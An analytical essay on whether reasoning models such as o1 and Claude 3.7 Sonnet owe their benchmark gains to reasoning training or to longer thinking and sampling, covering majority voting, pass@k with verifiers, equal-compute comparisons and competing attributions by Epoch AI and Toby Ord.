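The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. If it had submitted 50 of its programs at random, it would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

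All three scores come from the same trained model. The 206-point difference between the lowest and the highest depends entirely on which programs were submitted to the official judge. OpenAI's selection procedure gained a little over a quarter of those points. The other 149 were for programs that the system wrote but did not select.

The 362 points are therefore closer to a pass@k score than to a contest result, because with 10,000 submissions the judge acts as a perfect verifier, an advantage no human contestant has. The score shows that o1-ioi could write programs worth a gold medal, but it doesn't show that the model could pick them out from its other attempts.

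OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests separate the effects of training and selection more directly. The ordinary o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra programming training raised it to 1807, a filter that rejected any program failing the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The extra training thus added 134 points and selection added 407. On Codeforces's Elo-like scale, a 407-point lead means finishing ahead about 91% of the time.

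Later systems kept much of this approach, even though o3 did well with a simpler selection rule. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, also generated many programs, clustered them by behavior, ranked the clusters and submitted in rotation. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, they reached a gold medal score at the 2025 IOI. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a version that works in rounds of 40 candidates and shows the model the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds, so it can use those results in later attempts, whereas o1-ioi generated its samples independently. On one problem, the newer system scored more than 86 points within five rounds, or at most 200 programs.

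### Did voting inflate the published scores?

In OpenAI's bar charts for o1, the solid part of each bar showed pass@1, and a shaded extension showed the result of voting among 64 samples. A caption explained the shading, but Interconnects called it a commonly missed detail. OpenAI used the same shading for AIME when it released o3-mini in January 2025.

Voting did lift some headline scores from other companies. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), xAI advertised a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 on the 2025 AIME, based on a vote among 64 samples. With a single sample, Grok 3 scored 77.3%. Voting raised Grok 3 mini's score from 82% to 90.8%. An OpenAI employee publicly objected to how xAI had compared these results with o3-mini's score.

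There is little sign of such inflation on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared developers' reported scores with results from its own tests for eight models, one from each developer. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's result, for Mistral Large, to 2.8 points above it, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This test isn't very sensitive for any one model. Epoch's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a reported score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to stand out. The 5 points that voting added to o1-preview's score could go unnoticed, and the 0.7 points it added to o1's would. The eight results are more informative together. On average, the developers' figures were only about 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, so it's unlikely that most of the developers used voting without disclosing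 it.

That comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5, not o1. But Epoch AI's *o1* results list a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond for the version released in December 2024. That agrees with OpenAI's single-sample score of 77.3% from September, though OpenAI (2024) reported a slightly lower 75.7% for the December version.

The December figures also suggest that a higher score did not always require more reasoning. OpenAI reported that the new version scored 79.2% on AIME and o1-preview scored 42.0%, both with a single sample, and that the new version used 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview on an average request. OpenAI did not give the token counts or the reasoning effort for the AIME runs, so the new version may still have reasoned at length on those questions. If it didn't, most of the 37-point improvement came from a better model.

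## Can a chat model match o1 when it is given the same compute?

In OpenAI's published tests, GPT-4o had at most 64 samples per question. Other researchers have given GPT-4o and similar chat models more compute and more ways to use it. On a few tasks the chat models match o1, usually because a verifier picks out their correct answers. On hard math and logic problems they are mostly still far behind.

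### GPT-4o with up to a million tokens

Shortly after o1-preview came out in 2024, Epoch AI tried to match its score on GPQA using GPT-4o. According to the news site The Decoder, Epoch tried taking a majority vote among GPT-4o's independent answers and having the model revise its answer repeatedly. Both methods raised accuracy slightly, but GPT-4o stayed well below o1-preview even with a million output tokens. The gap persisted after Epoch allowed for o1-preview's higher price per token. Epoch extrapolated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 percentage points behind with $1,000 of output tokens.

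The Decoder doesn't make clear whether these amounts are for one question or the whole test. But even spread over a test the size of GPQA Diamond (198 questions), $1,000 is about $5 per question, which buys far more text than a single o1-preview answer contains. The extrapolation is uncertain, but it is probably generous to GPT-4o if Epoch extended the upward trend, because voting stops helping at some point.

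Epoch concluded that extra test-time compute alone doesn't explain o1-preview's lead. It suggested reinforcement learning and better search methods as likely causes and better training data as a possible one, but the experiment can't separate them.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, reports token counts that allow a rough comparison at equal budgets. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o averaged between 283 and 430 tokens per answer, depending on the subject, and o1 averaged between 2,161 and 4,979, including its hidden reasoning. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, the averages are about 370 and 3,500, so one o1 answer uses as many tokens as nine or ten from GPT-4o.

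With those 3,500 tokens, o1 scored 76.7%. In OpenAI's tests, a vote among 64 GPT-4o answers scored 56.1%, and 64 answers of average length would use nearly seven times as many tokens as o1 did. GPT-4o therefore scored about 20 points lower with at least as much compute, unless o1 uses about seven times as much compute per token. The two scores come from different labs, but the labs' scores for a single GPT-4o answer differ by only 2.5 points.

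### What voting and verifiers can recover

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the rest across many other answers. A vote among 64 samples is then right only about 17% of the time, because the common wrong answer usually wins. With thousands of samples, the vote is almost always wrong. If the model instead gave the correct answer 40% of the time and the common wrong answer 30%, the vote among 64 samples would be right about 83% of the time.

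A larger budget therefore doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. When that answer is correct, the number of samples needed depends on its lead over the second most common answer. If the correct answer has a 40% share and the second has 20%, about 40 samples are enough for the vote to be right 95% of the time. If the second has 30%, it takes about 190.

GPQA is a difficult test for voting, because each question has only three wrong options and the model's errors can't scatter very far.

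A verifier needs only one correct sample. If the samples are independent and each has probability p of being correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, 64 samples include a correct answer about 96% of the time. This table applies both calculations to four invented questions:

| One sample is correct | Share of the most common wrong answer | Vote among 64 is correct | At least one of 64 is correct |
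|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 40% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 20% | under 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 20% | under 1% | 6% |

The scores in the last column can be achieved only with a perfect verifier. On the third question, 64 samples would include about 3 correct answers and 61 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and one in 20 wrong ones would accept about three of each, so picking one of the accepted answers would succeed about half the time instead of 96%.

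A chat model can therefore catch up if it has at least a small chance of solving each problem and its answers can be checked reliably. Programming problems with good test cases can meet both conditions, and so can some ARC-AGI puzzles. Redwood Research sampled about 5,000 GPT-4o programs per puzzle and tested them on the puzzle's own examples. A typical chemistry question has no comparable check.

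### GPT-4o as its own judge

When there is no outside check, a tester can ask the chat model to judge its own work. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of this with GPT-4o in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and chooses one. In stepwise best-of-N, it breaks the problem into steps and chooses among N candidates at each step. They also tried Self-Refine and an agent workflow, in which task-specific instructions divide up the work and the model may use tools.

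The researchers used four benchmarks. The AIME set had 90 questions from 2022 to 2024, and the USACO set had 139 programming contest problems. HotpotQA questions require information from several documents. Collie tasks require text that meets exact constraints, such as a three-sentence paragraph that avoids certain words. The researchers removed HotpotQA and Collie questions that several other models could answer, so scores on these two are lower than on the full benchmarks.

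| | HotpotQA | Collie | USACO | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 13.1% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o, best of 8 | 16.4% | 38.5% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o, stepwise best of 4 | 15.7% | 19.6% | 0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o, Self-Refine | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, agent workflow | 15.0% | 46.1% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| o1-preview | 14.6% | 34.1% | 44.6% | 44.0% |

On AIME, no method brought GPT-4o close to o1-preview. The agent workflow came closer on USACO, reaching half of o1-preview's score. GPT-4o beat o1-preview on the other two benchmarks, with a single answer on Collie and with best-of-8 on HotpotQA, where it led by about five questions out of 274.

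The table probably understates what GPT-4o could do with o1-preview's budget. Eight GPT-4o answers together use fewer tokens than one average R1 chain of thought, according to DeepSeek's counts for competition problems. Some of the low scores also look like formatting failures. Wu and colleagues suspect that repeated rewriting made the answers drift from the required format, and a drop from 43.4% to zero on Collie is hard to explain otherwise.

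In a further test on HotpotQA, accuracy depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each question, and either GPT-4o or one of two specialized scoring models chose among them. Accuracy stayed below 15% with all three judges but rose to 33%, more than twice o1-preview's score, when people chose. GPT-4o had often written a correct answer that the automatic judges did not choose. On Collie, the automatic judges did nearly as well as people, so the weakness there was in the answers themselves.

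More samples didn't make up for a weak judge either. On HotpotQA, best-of-N stopped improving or got worse beyond eight samples with GPT-4o and two open chat models of about 70 billion parameters.

### GPT-4o with a perfect verifier

Balachandran and colleagues ran GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1 five times on each question. They compared o1's average score with GPT-4o's pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is correct, so the comparison didn't depend on a judge to pick GPT-4o's best answer.

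| | GPT-4o, average of 5 | GPT-4o, best of 5 | o1, average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.9% | 40.1% | 67.5% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 18.8% | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 88.9% |

Omni-MATH contains more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems. In 3SAT, the model has to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy every condition in a formula.

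GPT-4o seems to have caught up on GPQA Diamond, but this is weak evidence for the study's suggestion that simpler training, in which GPT-4o learned to pick out its own best answers, could have matched the reasoning models there. Each question has four options, so five random guesses and a perfect verifier would score 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 74.2%. On another multiple-choice test, of spatial relationships, the study found a gap of only five or six points between the chat models and the best reasoning model.

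Guessing helps much less on the other four benchmarks, where GPT-4o's best of five trails o1's average by 27 to 60 points. But five GPT-4o answers take only about half as many tokens as one o1 answer, at least on GPQA Diamond. So the study also included runs with up to 256 GPT-4o answers per question on AIME 2025 and on two sets of 100 traveling salesman problems, where the model has to find the shortest route through a group of cities.

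On the easier set, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42% to 95%, nearly equal to o1's. On the harder set, it barely changed. The number of possible routes helps explain the difference. Six cities allow 60 round trips, so 256 random routes would include the shortest about 99% of the time. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, so 256 random routes would include the shortest about 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o does better than chance, but it also has many more wrong routes to avoid when there are more cities.

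A user could obtain the chat model's best-of-k score on the easier set in practice, because a simple program can measure all 256 proposed routes and keep the shortest. Checking a 3SAT answer is just as easy, so the best-of-k score is achievable there too. However, 256 GPT-4o answers probably use many times more tokens than one answer from o1.

GPT-4o's score on AIME 2025 rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of answers. The verifier here was the answer key, which a user wouldn't have.

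The researchers also tested a serial method with up to 32 calls to GPT-4o. After each wrong answer, a second copy of the model saw the correct solution and gave feedback without revealing it. This helped on the easier traveling salesman problems but helped less than independent sampling on AIME. They suggest that GPT-4o has more trouble finding the flaw in a math solution than in a short route. o1 gained more from the feedback than from independent sampling, so its training may also have made it better at using criticism.

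### The same model with and without thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. These pairs are more closely matched than GPT-4o and o1. The study gave both members of each pair the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, so the one without thinking could use the tokens it saved to make more attempts.

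On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the versions with and without thinking performed about equally well. The thinking versions were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. Thinking may help more on harder problems. Another possibility is that the models' training data included problems and solutions from the older tests, which would help the versions without thinking recall answers. Shojaee and colleagues note that human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer exam may not have been harder.

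Pass@k favors whichever version makes more attempts, because it scores them as if a perfect verifier picked the best one. The tie on MATH-500 therefore doesn't mean a user would get equally good answers from both versions. The AIME results are stronger evidence for reasoning training, because the thinking versions scored higher even though pass@k favored the non-thinking ones.

To control difficulty more precisely, the researchers used four kinds of puzzles, with 25 samples for each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per sample. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

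On the smallest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The thinking versions often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. The thinking versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both versions scored zero on the largest. This is roughly what the pass@k formula predicts. Extra attempts help when each has some chance of success, p, but if p is close to zero, as it may have been for the versions without thinking on the medium puzzles, even hundreds of attempts help little.

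Critics have mostly objected to the study's claim that reasoning models run into a fundamental limit on the largest puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, according to one of its human authors, argues that limits on output length held the models back, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Output limits could explain some failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, since the shortest solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. They can't explain why models began to fail at eight disks, where the shortest solution has only 255 moves.

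These objections matter less for the comparison at equal budgets. Both versions score zero on an unsolvable puzzle. A length limit should hurt the thinking version more, because its reasoning counts toward the limit. Neither problem would produce the thinking versions' lead on medium-sized puzzles.

Some tasks may require serial compute because each step depends on the one before. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no problems such as whether a path connects two points in a network. With reasoning turned off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning at low, medium or high effort, accuracy stayed close to perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Voting doesn't help a model whose accuracy has fallen to chance, because a vote among any number of its answers is still right only half the time. A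 chat model that writes out brief reasoning would probably do better than GPT-5.2 did with none, but it would face the same difficulty on larger problems.

### When the untrained model overtakes the trained one

If a base model can solve a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may only make it succeed more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning.

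With one sample per question, the trained versions scored higher. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models overtook them on every math benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. One trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead also lost its lead as the number of samples grew.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a test has two questions. A base model solves question A in 10% of attempts and question B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero.

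| Samples per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The study found signs of the same trade-off in practice. Over one training run, single-sample accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could also produce this pattern, since a model that answers hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 such problems in grade-school math, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain. It solved seven on AIME, where one case was unclear and five of the other six had a valid chain. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

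The training still matters to users despite this finding. A base model that is right once in 20 attempts is little use without a verifier, and training that makes the correct answer the most common one also makes voting work. In the formula, training raises p, and a verifier has the same effect by raising k.

The study compared the models at equal numbers of samples, not equal compute. If a trained model writes longer chains than its base model, then at equal tokens the base model gets more samples and the curves cross sooner. With a perfect verifier, an equal-compute comparison would therefore favor the base model more than these results do.

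Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every number of samples, and they left open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale would also do so. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the teacher's guidance adds reasoning that the base model might never have produced itself, the result is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning on its own mostly raises the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce.

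It is unclear how far these findings apply to o1. Yue and colleagues used o1 only to write a few sample solutions to two AIME problems, and outsiders can't run the same test on o1 because OpenAI hasn't released its base model. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was probably also much larger in scale than the training of these open models.

It would be hard to see GPT-4o overtake o1 on current tests. In the Microsoft study, at least one of o1's five answers was correct on 29 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions (96.7%). GPT-4o solved four (13.3%) and would have to solve all 30 to beat even o1's five-sample score.

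### Is voting a poor use of the budget?

One objection to these comparisons is that they give the chat model plenty of compute but a poor way to use it. If GPT-4o could match o1 with a better method, its failure to do so with voting would be weak evidence for the value of reasoning training.

Several experiments with other models support the first part of this objection. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons for a while, summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. On a set of olympiad problems, a small model did significantly better when it used 256,000 tokens in one such sequence than when it used the same total for a vote among 16 sequences of 16,000 tokens each.

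*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Qwen3-32B. The paper's agent, Dolores, splits a task among many threads of reasoning, so it uses more tokens than simpler agents. To equalize the budgets, the researchers ran the strongest of the simpler agents several times on each task and took a majority vote. Voting changed its scores by between −1.9 and +2.4 percentage points, and Dolores remained ahead on all four benchmarks. The separate runs tended to fail in similar ways, so voting rarely recovered the right answer.

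Which test-time method works better can depend on the task. *TARo* (2026) tests a method that steers a model's choice of tokens as it writes. With Qwen2.5-3B, this method scored 64.8% on MATH-500, while a vote among eight answers scored 56.4% and used four times as much compute. On a set of medical questions, the vote did slightly better, scoring 10.6% to the steering method's 9.8%.

These results show that voting can waste much of a compute budget, but they don't show that GPT-4o would have done better with another method. Qwen3 models are newer than GPT-4o, and their training may already have prepared them for long reasoning. Serial methods have done poorly on older or smaller chat models. Repeated revision improved GPT-4o only slightly in Epoch's tests, Self-Refine lowered its AIME score in experiments by Wu and colleagues, and Mirzaei found that self-criticism did worse than voting at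 equal token counts. Much of what reasoning training provides may be the ability to use a long chain of thought.

The best counterexample is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model from before o1. Balachandran and colleagues cite work by Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) in which Gemini outperformed o1-preview by writing many answers and checking them itself. Its accuracy kept rising with more self-checking even after majority voting had leveled off. So a chat model can sometimes outscore an early reasoning model without an answer key. But the method uses tokens both to write many answers and to check them, so this result doesn't show that Gemini can match o1-preview with the same compute.

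## How do training and longer thinking share the gain over the chat model?

Two published estimates divide a reasoning model's gain between its training and its longer thinking. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI credited roughly half to each. Two months later, Toby Ord credited between 63% and 92% to longer thinking, depending on the benchmark. Both used the same data on Anthropic's Claude models, so their estimates differ because they divided the gain differently.

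### Converting scores into training compute

Benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with pre-training compute, the computation that goes into the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Ho and Berg asked how much more of it GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Researchers call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain and often use it to measure improvements in algorithms. The calculation has four steps:

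1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of training compute.
3. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the compute it corresponds to.
4. Divide that figure by the chat model's actual training compute.

Suppose a chat model trained with 1 unit of compute scores 50%, and on the curve, a chat model needs 9 units to score 77%. If a reasoning model built on the 1-unit chat model scores 77%, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 9, even if its own training took barely more than 1 unit.

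On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with o1-preview, o1 and o3 on MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice exams modeled on the AIME, and concluded that early reasoning models gained about a factor of 10. They also think reasoning training added less than 20% to these models' training compute. If so, OpenAI got the equivalent of a tenfold larger training run for a small fraction of the cost, but then had to pay for longer answers every time someone used the model.

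The gain varies a lot between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, reasoning models did no better than chat models.

The factor of 9 for o1 includes the gains from both training and longer thinking, because the curve relates scores to training compute and ignores how long each model thinks. To separate the two, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it can run with or without extended thinking. They took its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the chat model and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of Claude 3.7 once without extended thinking and three times with it, at different thinking budgets.

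Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so dividing the gain with thinking by the gain without it gives the contribution of thinking. Changing the model and turning on thinking contributed roughly equally. If the total gain were 10, for example, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. The plausible range for Claude runs from 1 to 100, they had few models to fit the curve to, and some of the benchmark questions may have been in the training data. They also ignored other improvements in pre-training, which may have made the estimated gains too low.

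### Comparing the models at equal tokens

Ho and Berg estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many output tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off. They found that turning it on multiplied Claude 3.7's output by a further 10 to 20. They mentioned the longer answers as a source of uncertainty but did not correct for them.

Ord separates the gain from training and the gain from longer output in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7's score against its number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through the points. The gain from training is the gap between this line and Claude 3.5's score at Claude 3.5's token count. The rest of the increase, along the line, is the gain from longer output.

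| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's answers on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond.

The mock AIME split is the least certain because Claude 3.5 scored close to zero, where a straight line fits poorly. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and reports that the gain from longer output was still much larger than the gain from training.

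Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make a model do more steps of reasoning within the computation for a single token. A harder problem with more steps then needs more tokens, however good the training, which plausibly explains the small gain at equal tokens. Epoch AI doubts that the extra inference cost will last but agrees with Ord that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought.

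Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* defines inference scaling as a rise in a model's cost relative to what a person would cost for the same task. An increase in tokens isn't enough, because a larger task takes a model more compute just as it takes a person more hours. The distinction matters when comparing generations of models that take on longer and longer tasks. It doesn't change the table, because a MATH problem takes a person the same time whichever model attempts it, so a thirtyfold increase in tokens is also a thirtyfold increase relative to the human cost.

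### Why the same data gave two answers

Most of the disagreement comes from the longer answers Claude 3.7 writes with thinking turned off. Ho and Berg counted them as part of the effect of training, whereas Ord counted them as longer output.

Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. On MATH level 5, a gain of 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase. If the non-thinking version lies on his line, writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Adding those to the 6 points at equal tokens raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, or 12 to 15 of the 34 points. Assuming a thirtyfold increase on the other two benchmarks as well, training's share is 50% to 58% on GPQA Diamond and 27% to 38% on the mock AIME. These splits are much closer to even than the ones without the adjustment.

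The choice of units accounts for some of the remaining difference. If the S-shaped curve is logistic and runs from 0% to 100%, then:

log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain) = (log-odds after − log-odds before) ÷ k

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and k is how much they rise with ten times as much pre-training compute. Splitting compute-equivalent gains therefore means splitting gains in log-odds, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100% than splitting percentage points does.

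Suppose a chat model scores 6%, the trained model scores 10% at the same length, and longer thinking raises that to 55%. These scores are invented to match Ord's gains of 4 and 45 points on the mock AIME. Training accounts for 8% of the total gain in points but 19% in log-odds, because going from 6% to 10% raises the odds of a correct answer by about three-quarters.

### From Claude to o1

Both estimates assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Ho and Berg infer this from Anthropic's description of the non-thinking Claude 3.7 as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet," which doesn't specify what changed. If Anthropic also used better data or a different base model, both estimates overstate the gain from reasoning training. Ord points out that this would strengthen his conclusion.

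The comparison also depends on Claude being a fair substitute for OpenAI's models. Anthropic built Claude 3.7 to work with or without extended thinking, and developers can set its thinking budget. o1 always thinks before it answers, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on it.

The launch chart for o1 allows a crude version, using Ord's reading of it (about 80% on AIME at the maximum, and 30 points less for every tenfold cut in compute) and GPT-4o's 9.3%. The split depends on how many times more compute o1 used than GPT-4o, so here it is for three guesses:

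| o1's compute relative to GPT-4o's | o1's score at GPT-4o's budget | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 47% | 38 points | 33 points |
| 30 times | 36% | 26 points | 44 points |
| 100 times | 20% | 11 points | 60 points |

The first guess is the ratio between R1's and GPT-4o's average response lengths on DeepSeek's competition problems. The maximum setting in OpenAI's tests could easily have used longer chains than R1. Training's share of the AIME gain could therefore range from about 15% to a little over half, depending on the actual ratio, which OpenAI hasn't published. The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues down to GPT-4o's token budget and that o1 can reach an answer in so few tokens.

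### The order of the steps

Ho and Berg, like Ord, start with the chat model and first count the gain from changing the weights, then the gain from lengthening the output. The split can be very different if the length changes first.

There are four possible combinations of training and length. For MATH level 5, Ord's figures fill three of them, measured in points above Claude 3.5:

| | Normal length | 30 times as long |
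|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0 | x |
| After reasoning training | +6 | +34 |

The missing figure, x, is the number of points Claude 3.5 would gain from 30 times as many tokens without any reasoning training. If training is counted first, it accounts for 6 of the 34 points and longer output accounts for 28. If longer output is counted first, it accounts for x points and training accounts for 34 − x.

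Nobody has measured x for Claude 3.5, but voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4.1 points. If x is about 4, training accounts for 30 of the 34 points (88%) in the second order, compared with 18% in the first, even though the models and scores are the same in both.

Statisticians describe this as an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. The total gain has three parts:

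34 = 6 (training alone) + x (length alone) + (28 − x) (both together)

With x at 4, the third part, the interaction, is 24 points, or about 70% of the total. Those points appear only when a model has both the training and the longer output, so any rule for dividing them is a convention. The Shapley value, a well-known rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over both orders of adding them. It would give training 18 points and longer output 16, which is close to Ho and Berg's even split only because the rule divides the interaction equally.

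If x were 28, there would be no interaction, and Ord's split would be right in either order. His account implies that x is much smaller, because he writes that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use much longer chains productively. On that view, the 28 points are available only because of the training. His split is a sound estimate of what the trained model would lose if it had to be as brief as the chat model, but it doesn't measure what the chat model would have gained if Anthropic had skipped the training and let it write more.

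The missing score is also hard to define because it depends on how the chat model uses its tokens. Ideally, we would test a chat model that can make good use of a single chain of thought 30 times as long. But developers produce that ability through reasoning training, so a model that has it is no longer the chat model.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a reasoning model's behavior to steer a base model toward particular kinds of reasoning steps as it wrote, without changing the base model's weights. The share of the performance gap that this recovered depended strongly on whether the reasoning model had learned to reason by reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's chains of thought. For one of these two groups, it was roughly 76%. This suggests that some base models can already do most of the reasoning steps they need and that training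 mainly teaches them when to use each one. However, the timing of the steps came from a trained model, so the experiment did not fully remove the effect of training.

### An experiment with all four scores

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured small models before and after reinforcement learning at a range of token limits, so it has a score for every combination of model and limit. The models could already reason at length before the extra training, so the results don't describe the step from a chat model to a reasoning model, but they do show how large the interaction between training and length can be.

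In one run, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on math problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and no reward for unfinished answers. These are the scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams:

| Token limit in the test | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

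Going from the original model at 8,000 tokens to the trained model at 64,000 gains 47.3 points, but training's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. If training comes first, it adds 41.2 points, or 87% of the gain, and the higher token limit adds 6.1. If the higher limit comes first, it adds 69.6 points and training then lowers the score by 22.3.

The reversal appeared in all 18 of the repeated math runs, which covered three models from different developers. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the same training raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by an average of 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens and lowered it by 30.2 points at 64,000.

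Some of the advantage at low limits exists because the original model rarely finishes. At 8,000 tokens, it hit the limit on 95% of the AIME questions. To account for this, Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the original model's thinking at the limit and made it answer. At 4,000 tokens, this raised its AIME score by 8.9 points, far less than the training did. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the score by 56.2 points, so a low score there mostly meant that the model had reached the limit before answering.

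They also tried to make the trained model think for longer by deleting its final answer, adding the word "Wait" and having it continue, up to four times. At the 64,000-token limit, this added nothing on AIME and 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond. The model had become better at short chains of thought but had lost most of its ability to benefit from long ones.

For o1, reasoning training seems to have had the opposite effect and made long chains more useful. The length limit during training is a likely reason for the difference. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained on easier problems, which fit within the limit more often, the gain at 8,000 tokens shrank to 11.6 points and the loss at 64,000 tokens shrank to 6.8 points. The effect of reasoning training therefore depends on the training problems and the length limit, so we can't measure it on Claude and apply the result to o1. OpenAI hasn't disclosed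 which problems or length limit it used.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the token limit during training and tested every model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On problems like those in training, raising the training limit above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement. On unfamiliar problems, accuracy kept rising as the training limit increased. Since the test limit was the same for every model, this supports the view that training itself makes a difference. However, the models weren't compared at equal compute, because those trained with a high limit learned to write longer responses and so probably used more of the 4,096 tokens.

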